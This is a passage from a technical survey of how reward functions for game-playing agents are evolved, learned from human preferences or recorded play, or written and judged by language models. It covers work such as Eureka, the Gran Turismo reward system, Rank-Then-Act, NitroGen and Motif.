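The reward function found for losing contains no information. An agent that learns nothing already loses almost every point, so a better signal was unnecessary. The reward function for long rallies is less obvious because it also rewards the agent when the ball gets past the opponent, which ends the rally. It produced rallies of about 187 steps on average, compared with 155 for a baseline agent that was rewarded as long as neither player scored.

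The fitness measure for winning counted points scored but ignored points conceded, so the search did not quite optimise for winning. At the last test, the agent with the surviving reward function had scored 505 points and conceded 385. A baseline agent rewarded only when it scored had scored 482 and conceded 289. The baseline won a larger share of the points but came second on the fitness measure.

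### Adjusting a reward by gradient

Evolution tests a changed reward to see whether it helps. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, instead calculated which way to change it. Their agent learns from the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward produced by a second network. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and η for those of the reward network, each round has two steps:

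1. Training changes θ to θ′ so as to increase the combined reward.
2. The method changes η so that the step from θ to θ′ would have earned more of the game's own reward.

The second step uses the chain rule:

change in score per unit of η = (change in score per unit of θ′) × (change in θ′ per unit of η)

Suppose η is a bonus for shooting and θ controls how often the agent shoots. Raising η by 0.1 makes the next training step increase θ by an extra 0.02. If the score rises by 5 points per unit of θ, the higher bonus adds 0.1 points, so the method raises η. It lowers η if shooting reduces the score.

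The learned reward improved scores in all 15 Atari games the researchers tried, by more than 10 per cent in nine of them. However, for each game they reported the best of 24 combinations of settings, while the ordinary agent kept its defaults. They also clipped the game's rewards, which made the search favour frequent scoring. In five simulated robot tasks with delayed rewards, the method helped in four and hurt in one, without tuning for individual tasks.

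The learned rewards are hard to interpret. For most actions, the reward varied during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed reward for each button. The researchers did not identify which events it rewarded.

Smaller games made the rewards easier to read. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained one reward network across many agents' lives, each starting from a random policy. The network received the agent's whole history, and its fitness measure was the total game reward over a life. It learned several useful patterns:

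- When a hidden goal stayed in one place throughout a life, the network rewarded visits to new squares until the agent found the goal, then rewarded going straight there.
- When the values of three objects changed between lives, it encouraged the agent to try the two that might be best and then stick with the better one. It discouraged the third, which was never worth collecting.
- When two objects swapped values every 250 attempts, it began to penalise the agent's current habit a few attempts before the swap, which made the agent less committed to it.

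The learned reward still worked when the researchers reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or changed the learning algorithm. Methods that reused a trained policy did poorly with reversed controls, although one of them had beaten the learned reward on the original tasks. Rewards have an advantage for general game playing because they can define a useful result without specifying the buttons that produce it. But these tests used small grids, and the objects kept their meanings.

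### Thirteen events in Capture the Flag

DeepMind used an evolutionary search in a much larger game, a version of Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing.

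They therefore trained 30 agents together, each with its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or being tagged. People decided whether each event was good or bad, and the initial weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10. The inner loop trained each agent on its weighted events. The outer loop periodically compared pairs of agents by their team's chance of winning, and the worse agent could copy the better one's policy, reward weights and training settings. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent.

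Changes of this size can never turn a negative weight positive, so the search could adjust the experts' opinions about events but not reverse them. If the designers set a penalty for being tagged, evolution could shrink it towards zero but could not turn it into a reward for acting as bait.

The weights changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The agents also began waiting in the opponents' base early on, often followed teammates midway through training and then mostly stopped, and defended their home base more towards the end, which is consistent with the higher penalty. Their skill was also improving, so the timing can't prove that the weights caused these changes in style.

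Comparing otherwise identical agents isolates the effect of the evolved rewards more clearly. Pairs of agents collected flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents, a task they had not trained for. Agents trained on Quake's standard points scored 14 flags per match, and those with evolved weights scored 23. A network that worked on two timescales raised the total to 37. In the full game, pairs of such agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people.

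The agents still had habits that people could exploit. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional games testers won consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On new maps, they won only 25 per cent of games. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation. Copying a stronger agent spreads its policy along with its reward, which probably makes diversity harder to maintain.

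### Learning the update rule instead

In later work, DeepMind left the game's reward unchanged and searched for the *update rule*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent. The temporal-difference rule from the corridor game is a hand-written example. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a way to learn an entire rule, including what the agent should predict (not necessarily a value function) and how it should learn from those predictions.

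*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to a population of agents in many complex environments. The predictions that emerged contained signs of upcoming large rewards and of how uncertain the agent's choices would soon be. They therefore partly serve as a heuristic, although nobody specified which events matter.

The first rule, Disco57, beat hand-designed rules on the Atari games. Oh and colleagues also found that it worked on three benchmarks that were not part of the search: ProcGen (a set of games with generated levels), Crafter, and the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, learned from more varied environments and did even better. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than any of the reward searches provide, but the agents still need each game to supply a reward.

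Another DeepMind project, described in *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, searches over program code. It used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information. One result was a new form of regret minimisation, a method that shifts play towards moves that would have done better in the past. Here too, the search changes how an agent learns from payoffs but not the payoffs themselves.

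### The price of a better reward

Someone still has to supply the fitness measure, although in games with a clear winner the rules provide one. The outer loop needs only one number for each trained agent, so it can use a result that comes too rarely to train on directly. But if no candidate ever produces a win, they all get the same fitness and the search can't choose between them.

A bad fitness measure can make reward hacking worse. In CoastRunners, a search that used the game's score as its fitness measure would select reward functions that train the boat to circle the lagoon more efficiently. A search that uses win rate does nothing to preserve a second style of play that wins slightly less often.

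Testing more candidates takes more compute. The sparse-reward Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, so training one for each of 3,240 rewards would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours. The Capture the Flag system changed the reward weights during training instead of starting again for every new reward, but it still ran 30 agents, each with more than four years of game time. The gradient method from 2018 needs only one agent, but it evaluates a reward by its effect on the next update and can miss benefits that appear later. Better candidates also reduce the compute needed, which is one reason to have language models propose them.

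The search can also fit one learner or one family of games too closely. Booth and colleagues' rankings changed with the learner's discount factor, and the Capture the Flag weights refer to flags and tags, so they would be useless in chess. It is also hard to tell which kind of search is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to a severe lack of earlier comparisons between ways of learning such algorithms.

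A fair test for general game playing would keep whole games out of the search, as the GVGAI organisers did with their secret games, and compare the compute used by the search with the training compute it saves on new games. A search that used 10,000 GPU-hours and saved 100 on each new game would take 100 games to make up for the compute it used.

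## Learning rewards from human preferences and recorded play

An automated search for a reward function needs a fitness measure, and some goals are hard to express even as one number per game. But people who can't define good play may still recognise it, or be able to play well. Researchers have therefore fitted reward functions to people's judgements of short clips and inferred them from recorded games. Others have trained agents to copy the recordings without using a reward.

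### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never received the game's score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent played and learned from rewards predicted by a neural network, the *reward model*.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, called them equal or marked them as impossible to compare.
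3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The third process needs a link between rewards and choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The model assumes that

P(person prefers the first clip) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the chance that the person picks the clip with the higher total is 73 per cent, and if they are equal, it is 50 per cent. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into the chance that one player beats the other. After a person chooses, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. If the person picks the clip with the total of 2, for example, its total rises and the other's falls. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

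Only the difference between the totals matters, so the comparisons determine how much one event is worth relative to another. If people prefer a clip with a capture to an otherwise identical clip without one 75 per cent of the time, the fitted reward for a capture is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, though. If the clips have the same length, adding 0.2 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy may change. In the corridor game, walking to the exit would then earn 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28, while shuttling between two empty squares forever would earn 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, a standard step that sets the zero point by convention rather than from people's comparisons.

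### Preference learning on Atari

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Agents learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback, with people judging less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

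With about an hour of feedback, the method also taught agents behaviour that the standard rewards didn't cover. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and an agent in a driving game learned to move with the flow of traffic. It would be hard to write a reward by hand that correctly captured either behaviour.

Preferences give an agent little information about situations it never reaches. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by starting from recordings of an expert. Their agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons per game, 500 of them at the start.

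Agents trained on both preferences and recorded play beat agents trained only by imitation in seven of nine Atari games and outplayed people in two, without using the games' scores as rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with recordings and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

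A program made most of these comparisons by checking which clip earned more points in the game, and contractors did so in only some of the runs. The main results therefore show that the method can recover an existing score, but they are weaker evidence that it can capture a goal nobody has written down.

Ibarz and colleagues also found reward hacking, which persisted only when the reward model received no new comparisons. For example, if every preferred clip from an adventure game shows the player approaching a key, the reward model may reward being near the key, and the agent can hover beside it without picking it up. People who are still comparing clips will soon see the hovering and mark it down, but a frozen reward model will keep rewarding it. Christiano and colleagues likewise report that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped agents from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

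This makes preference learning awkward for general game playing, because someone has to keep watching while the agent learns each new game. At three to five seconds per comparison, 6,800 comparisons take about six to nine hours. Doing this for 100 games would take 570 to 940 hours of work, unless a language or vision model made the comparisons instead.

### Inferring a reward from recorded play

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes recordings of a good player and looks for a reward function under which that play would be optimal. Many reward functions qualify. A reward of zero for everything does, since every policy is then equally good, and potential-based shaping can turn any reward that fits into countless others with the same best policies. Even rewards that look sensible can imply different goals. If someone in the corridor always walks right to the exit, the recordings fit both a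 reward of 1 for reaching the exit and a reward of 0.1 for each step right with a penalty of 0.1 for each step left. These two rewards lead to different play only when the game changes. If the exit and the pit trade places, an agent trained on the first reward walks left and wins, while an agent trained on the second walks right into the pit.

When several reward functions fit the recorded play, a method needs a further assumption to choose among them, such as a preference for simple ones. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as having the same aim as inverse reinforcement learning but using people's comparisons instead of their play. Comparisons can include bad play, so they rule out some rewards that recordings of experts do not.

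Inverse reinforcement learning had little success with video games at first. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites 2018 tests in which the leading methods failed on Atari games, even with recordings of near-perfect play and extensive tuning. It also notes that most such methods need a record of which buttons the player pressed, which ordinary video doesn't contain.

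### A reward from shuffled video

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn rewards from ordinary video. The method is based on the idea that if a player is making progress, the order of events should be visible in the images. For example, a half-finished puzzle appears to come later than an untouched one.

In the first stage, a model that reads images and text learns to put frames of expert play in order. It receives the first frame of a clip in its proper place and the rest shuffled, then writes a short description of each shuffled frame and a rank for how late it comes. Shuffling stops the model from simply ranking frames in the order it received them. The training reward is the Spearman correlation between the predicted ranks and the true order. Without ties, the correlation for n frames is

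ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's predicted and true rank. If the model ranks four frames 1, 3, 2, 4, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed one −1.

In the second stage, the ranking model stays fixed and a new agent plays the game. After every 15 steps, the model receives the latest frames in two different shuffles and predicts their real order each time. The agent's reward is the average correlation between the predicted and real orders, and it gets no reward from the game itself. In one example, a character moving towards the end of a level earned 0.77, while one that went back and forth earned −0.04 because no order of its frames looked more natural than another.

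Maksyuta and colleagues tested how well the ranking transfers in Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game. They trained ranking models on single levels, on all eight levels together, and on 70 YouTube playthroughs of other Game Boy games. The table shows correlations on four of the levels.

| Ranking model trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
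| Level 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Level 3 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| All eight levels | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 70 other playthroughs | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Transfer between single levels was uneven. A model trained on level 1 was useful on level 4 but not on level 3. The model trained on 70 playthroughs had no Catrap in its training data, yet its correlation was positive on all eight levels and averaged 0.40, compared with 0.57 for the model trained on all eight levels.

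The researchers then trained agents on these rewards in three Catrap levels and the opening of a Kirby game. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five runs in the first three rows and three runs in the others.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | **40%** |
| Untrained ranking model | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
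| Rank-Then-Act, main runs | **100%** | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Trained on other Game Boy games | **100%** | 47% | **60%** | 20% |
| Trained on simulated robot tasks | **100%** | **87%** | 53% | 13% |
| Trained on videos of people assembling sofas | **100%** | 7% | 20% | 0% |

The ranking rewards mostly beat a plain reward for finishing the level in Catrap, but did much worse than it in Kirby. Success varied a lot between runs, so the differences between training videos may be partly luck. Still, the robot videos worked about as well as the Game Boy ones, which suggests that the ranking model learned something general about what progress looks like, not just the habits of Game Boy players.

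The agents in the table were built on a pretrained model, which might already have been able to play such puzzles. A small network without pretraining also did well. When given a single reward at the end of each attempt, it finished levels 2 and 4 every time.

The learned reward can still be too high or too low. A ranking model trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a character walking into a dead end, and another gave only 0.15 to clear progress in Kirby, where the background moves. The reward also depends on the length of the window being scored. Maksyuta and colleagues spliced forward and reversed footage of a robot task and a maze into a loop that went nowhere. The loop kept earning reward in one-second windows, because each brief movement looked orderly, but the reward levelled off or fell when the windows were three to five seconds long. An agent trained with very short windows might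 therefore learn to go in circles, as the boat did in CoastRunners.

The ranking model is appealing for a general game player because it takes little compute and human effort to build. Training it for 200 steps takes about two hours on four GPUs, and the same model can then serve many games. Training an agent on one level takes up to a day on a single GPU. The method needs recordings of someone playing a similar game well, but no human judgments.

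### Copying recorded play

An agent can learn to play without a reward from recordings that include the player's inputs. In *imitation learning*, also called behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict the recorded player's next action, then plays by acting on its predictions. But it is hard to find enough recordings that include the inputs.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected 71,000 hours of internet videos from 818 creators who show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The practice began mostly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. The researchers trained a network to read the gamepad, and it identified the state of the buttons correctly in 96 per cent of frames. They hid the gamepad from the agent so that it could not read the button presses off the screen.

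After filtering, 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games remained. The agent, NitroGen, learned entirely by imitation, and it sees one frame and produces the next 16 actions. On 30 tasks in ten commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a place, it had some success in very different kinds of games. It did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised. Magne and colleagues also left one game out of the training, then trained the agent on a limited number of recordings of that game. It completed 10 per cent more tasks on average than an agent trained from scratch on the same recordings, and up to 52 per cent more with only 30 hours of play to learn from. Both figures are relative, so a 52 per cent gain could mean a rise from 25 to 38 per cent of tasks.

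ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on over 20,000 hours of recorded play from about 500 games, with keyboard and mouse inputs. Many of the players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, and the agent learned to produce thoughts as well as actions. More than 90 per cent of recorded actions repeat the one before, for instance because a player is holding down a key, so an agent can predict most of them correctly by always repeating the previous action. The developers therefore halved the weight of an action each time it repeated, so a key held for ten frames counts about as much as two separate actions.

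Game-TARS also had a second round of training that superficially resembled reinforcement learning. At moments where the agent had mispredicted the recorded player's action, it generated candidate thoughts, and the developers kept those that led it to the action the player had taken. This tied the agent more closely to human play and gave it no way to learn that a different action would have worked better. Later training added recordings of programs writing code and using other software. The agent roughly doubled the success rate of the best earlier agent on Minecraft tasks, and in some unfamiliar browser games it did nearly as well as people playing for the first time.

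The Lumine agents have completed the longest games so far. The first, described in *Lumine* (2025), learned from recorded play and then from examples of reasoning. It completed the first act of a Genshin Impact storyline, which takes about an hour, as efficiently as an expert. It also played through the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail, without further training.

Its successor was trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, according to *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), and completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and that of Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also finished Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was not in its training data. According to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), an average player needs about 27.3 hours for the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, and 14 of the 35 games in the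 evaluation were new to the agent. Faisal adds that the published material gives no success rates or retry counts for individual games. The abstract of *Lumine 2* names gameplay as the training material and mentions no reward function, though a later training stage could have used one.

Zou attributes the remaining failures mainly to memory and learning from play, and no longer to control of the character. Breadth of data seems to matter more than the richness of any one game. Kaneko (2026) reports in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究* that an agent that learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft got no better at other games.

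### Whose style the agent learns

These methods all still learn what good play is from people, either those who judged the clips or those who made the recordings, even though no expert has to write it down.

The driving agent that kept pace with traffic shows how directly judges can set a style of play, since different instructions to the contractors would have produced a different driver in the same game. Judges can also influence style unintentionally. Ibarz and colleagues analysed the comparisons and found that their annotator favoured clips in which the agent explored in particular directions. A reward model fitted to those choices rewards the agent for following the annotator's hunch about where to go.

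Short clips probably add their own bias. In the board game with two plans, someone who watches two seconds of a sacrifice sees a lost piece but not the attack that wins 30 moves later. Most people would prefer a clip of a capture. If they did so 75 per cent of the time, the fitted reward would be 1.1 per capture. Assuming a win is still worth 1, this is far above the 0.02 bonus at which the material plan looks better, so the judges would have recreated the expert's capture heuristic. Longer clips would help, but each comparison would take longer and give less information about which moment mattered.

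An agent that maximises a reward settles on the plan with the highest reward, whereas a perfect copy of a group of players uses each plan as often as they do. If 70 per cent of recorded players attack and 30 per cent defend, the copy attacks in 70 per cent of its games and defends in the rest. In practice, a copy can easily lose this mixture. Suppose each plan takes two decisions, and the screen at the second gives no clue about the first. An agent that sees only the current screen makes each choice independently, so it defends twice in 9 per cent of games instead of 30, and in 42 per cent it mixes the two plans, which no recorded player did. An agent with memory can stay with the plan it started, but any agent that always takes the most likely action will never defend.

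The choice of recordings matters just as much. Fifteen games supplied over 1,000 hours each to NitroGen, together more than a third of the total, and action role-playing games make up 35 per cent of all the hours. The developers looked for both casual and competitive players to balance the collection. But they also discarded every stretch in which the player was pressing something less than half the time, which removed 45 per cent of the footage, because agents trained on the full recordings did nothing too often. This filter would remove much of the play of someone who hides and waits, so it also acts as a heuristic that favours busy play. *Game-TARS* criticises a similar filter in earlier work because waiting is sometimes the right move.

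Game-TARS learned habits from the recordings it was trained on. It kept pressing common keys, such as W to walk forward, whatever was on the screen, which its developers call "behavioral inertia". It also pressed the space bar to jump in games where its instructions named another key. To counter this, the developers randomly reassigned keys during training and told the agent the new assignments. Reassigning keys breaks the habit of pressing particular ones, but it would not remove a preference for walking forward.

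There is some direct evidence that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the player it imitates. In the racing game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues used recordings from a fairly poor expert, and agents that started from those recordings did worse than agents that learned from preferences alone. Enduro was also the one game in which the trained agents outplayed people under every condition, so training on preferences could overcome a bad start, a correction that pure imitation lacks.

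The Enduro result shows an effect on strength, however, and there is less evidence about style. The main results for NitroGen and Rank-Then-Act are success rates, which don't measure whether the agents play like one another or like the people in the videos. Researchers could use existing tools, such as Lin and colleagues' playstyle distance, to compare a copying agent with each player it learned from. Recordings of enough different players may even widen an agent's repertoire, and DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used human games partly to keep its strategies varied.

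## Language and vision models that write or judge rewards

Language models have learned about many games from rules, guides and player discussions, and researchers use this knowledge in two ways. Some have a model write the reward function as code, which gives an automated search better candidates than random changes would. Others have a model judge the agent's play in place of the people who compare clips in preference learning.

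### Writing a reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a loop that many later systems follow. Their system, Eureka, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward it contained. The code shows which quantities a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip on a robot hand.
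2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each with named components. One reward for turning an object added 0.5 times a score for the object's angle and 0.3 times a score for how close the fingertips were, then subtracted 0.2 times a penalty for fast rotation.
3. A new agent trains on each reward that runs without errors.
4. A fitness measure scores the trained agents.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its fitness and a record of how each component changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

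For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, with 16 candidates per round, for a total of 400. Writing 16 at once protects against faulty code. If each had only a 30 per cent chance of running, the chance that all 16 would fail is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. The record in step 5 helps because a fitness score alone does not show why a reward failed. If the record shows that one component stayed flat throughout training, for example, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Without this record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

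Eureka's rewards produced better agents than the benchmark designers' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Eureka's search could try many rewards and keep the best, whereas the designers supplied only one for each task. But other researchers had tuned the training settings to suit the designers' rewards.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better agents than the human rewards did. Eureka also improved on human rewards, even poor ones, when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This fits the mistakes experts made in Hungry Thirsty, where they ranked states sensibly but misjudged how the rewards would add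 up.

The loop needs a fitness measure, which the robot benchmarks supplied. In the board game with two plans, a search that compares win rates would correct an oversized capture bonus if at least one candidate reward sets the bonus below 0.02. If all 16 candidates set it higher, every agent gathers material and the search has no better reward to select.

Eureka can use a person's written comments in place of a fitness measure. In one test, it used comments to train a simulated humanoid to run with a steadier gait. This humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one Eureka had trained with the fitness measure, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it. The fitness measure did not capture the difference in style that people noticed.

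Eureka could train so many agents because its simulator can speed up learning by up to three orders of magnitude. Generals.io agents trained with shaped rewards had a clear lead after 24 GPU-hours. Training each of the 80 candidates in a single search for that long would take 1,920 GPU-hours for one game.

### A racing agent without a fitness measure

A racing driver should win without ramming other cars or cutting corners, which is hard to express as one number. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the fitness measure with a vision-language model, which can read both images and text. They worked with Gran Turismo 7, whose expert-designed agent, GT Sophy, already outraced top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined GT Sophy's reward over time.

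The new system's goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It had no access to the game's source code, only to a list of the quantities a reward could use, which the researchers had carefully named and explained. Each round had five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes ten rewards. It first describes the components in words, then writes the code and gives each component a weight.
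2. A filter keeps the five rewards that best fit the judgements from earlier rounds.
3. Five agents train, one on each reward, for 300 epochs of 6,000 training steps.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents, and a version of the preference formula turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and writes comments on its driving. GPT-4o uses them, together with that agent's reward and training record, to write the next ten rewards.

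For step 4, the researchers cut up to three minutes of each agent's driving into 15-second clips. GPT-4.1 described the two agents' clips side by side, using images and data from the game. A language model then read the descriptions and picked the better driver.

After four rounds, the researchers trained new agents on the last winning reward for 1,500 epochs, about as long as GT Sophy's training. They repeated the process ten times from different random seeds. The method takes a lot of compute. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The four rounds add 20 agents at about two days each, so one run with a single final agent takes roughly 50 GPU-days.

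In the tests, each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent was valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents, a rule that favoured GT Sophy. The researchers also tested two simpler versions of the method, one that wrote and trained a single reward per round and one that replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

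| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | **10/10** | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | **3/10** | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the leader | **243 m** | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance to the leader was 318 metres. A person with over 25 years' experience of the series averaged 549 metres.

The full system beat an expert-designed reward in three of ten runs, starting from one sentence and receiving at most four sets of comments per run. With only ten runs per version, the difference between three and one could easily be luck, but the drop from ten valid agents to three is much less likely to be. Without human comments, agents tended to collide too much or leave the track too often, so the comments probably helped most with clean driving. All the comments came from one of the researchers,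 so an expert still guided the agents, but in words instead of code. The main tests also covered only one car on one track.

### How reliable the judge and the filter were

To check GPT-4.1's choices, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from videos. Two people agreed with each other 78.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1's choices matched a person's 74.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, so the model's gain over guessing was about 85 per cent of a second person's.

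Most of GPT-4.1's accuracy came from the game's data. It agreed with people 71.5 per cent of the time with data alone and 63.0 per cent with video alone. This gap matters for general game playing because a program often has only the screen. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may judge video better.

The filter in step 2 is meant to save training time by testing a reward on recorded driving before any agent learns from it. It calculates the average reward for each recording in a pair and checks whether the preferred recording gets the higher average. If the reward agrees with P of D past preferences, its alignment score is

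σ = (2P − D) / D

A reward that matches 8 of 10 preferences scores (16 − 10) / 10, or 0.6. One that matches 5 scores 0, no better than a random reward, and one that matches none scores −1.

The researchers found that the filter needed about 100 preferences to predict comfortably above chance which rewards would train better agents. Each round added only ten, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last, and it probably contributed little to the results. Ten rounds of this size or judgements collected in advance would supply enough preferences, but the preferences would have to come from the same game or one with the same quantities.

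### Unlike the expert's reward, but like one another

The Gran Turismo study also shows how the choice of reward writer might affect style. The researchers calculated every generated reward on the same recorded races and measured how closely it followed GT Sophy's reward. This similarity barely predicted how well agents placed after 300 epochs (correlation −0.177), so an agent can race well without its reward closely matching the expert's.

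The model's rewards were much more like one another than like GT Sophy's. The researchers took one whose agent had beaten GT Sophy and adjusted the weights of the others to match it as closely as possible, which raised the average correlation to nearly 1.0. Adjusting the weights to match GT Sophy's reward also raised the correlation, but the rewards still differed noticeably from GT Sophy's. The model's ten rewards therefore differed mainly in how they weighted similar components.

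All 200 generated rewards covered progress around the track, collisions and leaving the track, and 91 per cent encouraged smooth driving. The 55 per cent that rewarded staying near the centre line could favour tidy driving over a quicker line, because fast drivers use the full width of the road in corners. Only 8.5 per cent rewarded closing the gap to the car ahead.

The instructions to use as few components as possible and to avoid large changes between rounds may have contributed to the similarity. These limits make it easier to see what a revision did, but they discourage the model from trying a different idea. Prompting the model for variety during the search might reduce the similarity.

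Rewards with similar components don't guarantee similar driving, because weights can change an agent's style, as Shannon noted for chess. The researchers took rewards from two weak runs and adjusted their weights to match the best reward almost perfectly. This improved one agent, while the other gained places but collided more than expected, possibly because collisions are rare, so two rewards can match at almost every moment and still differ when a crash occurs. The study compared rewards and results, so it is unknown whether the agents drove in similar styles.

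Changing the description could produce an obviously different style. The researchers asked for one agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible, and each took only one run. No one had previously trained agents to do either in Gran Turismo 7. People who watched the videos confirmed both behaviours, but nobody measured how close the agents came to the best possible reverse driving or drifting. A designer can therefore get a new style by describing it, without knowing how to write its reward, but someone still has to think of the style.

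### A model's preferences in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had a language model judge events in NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon whose levels change every time. About 10 to 20 per cent of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." Their method, Motif, has four steps:

1. The researchers record games played by agents at different stages of training on the game's score.
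2. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, reads two messages at a time and chooses the better one, or neither. It never sees the screen or controls the player.
3. A reward model learns from these choices, using the same formula as for human preferences.
4. A new agent trains on the resulting reward, with or without the game's own.

To stop the agent from repeating one event, Motif divides the reward for a message by N^β, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. With β at 1, if opening a door earns 1 point the first time, it earns 1/2 point the second time and 1/3 the third. Opening it 100 times would earn about 5.2 points in total instead of 100. Motif also ignores messages with low rewards, since Llama 2's judgements are noisy.

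Agents trained only on Motif's reward got higher scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. On tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, Motif made clear progress. Agents trained on the game's reward failed completely, even with a bonus from random network distillation, the curiosity method used on Montezuma's Revenge.

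Klissarov and colleagues think Motif helps because it rewards events that tend to lead to progress. For example, the agent gets a reward for opening a door before it has found anything behind it, so the reward works somewhat like a value function. Larger Llama 2 models also gave better results on the one task where the researchers compared them.

The rewards also changed how the agents played. The agent trained on the score rushed to deeper levels of the dungeon, where monsters are more dangerous, to collect gold and the reward for reaching new levels. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It was also less likely to kill its pet. The agent trained on both used these fighting skills to go deeper, but died sooner.

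Adding a sentence to Llama 2's instructions pushed the agents towards a chosen style. The improvements below are relative to instructions with no hints about how to play.

| Added preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect gold | 106% more gold |
| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
| Fight monsters | 150% more kills |

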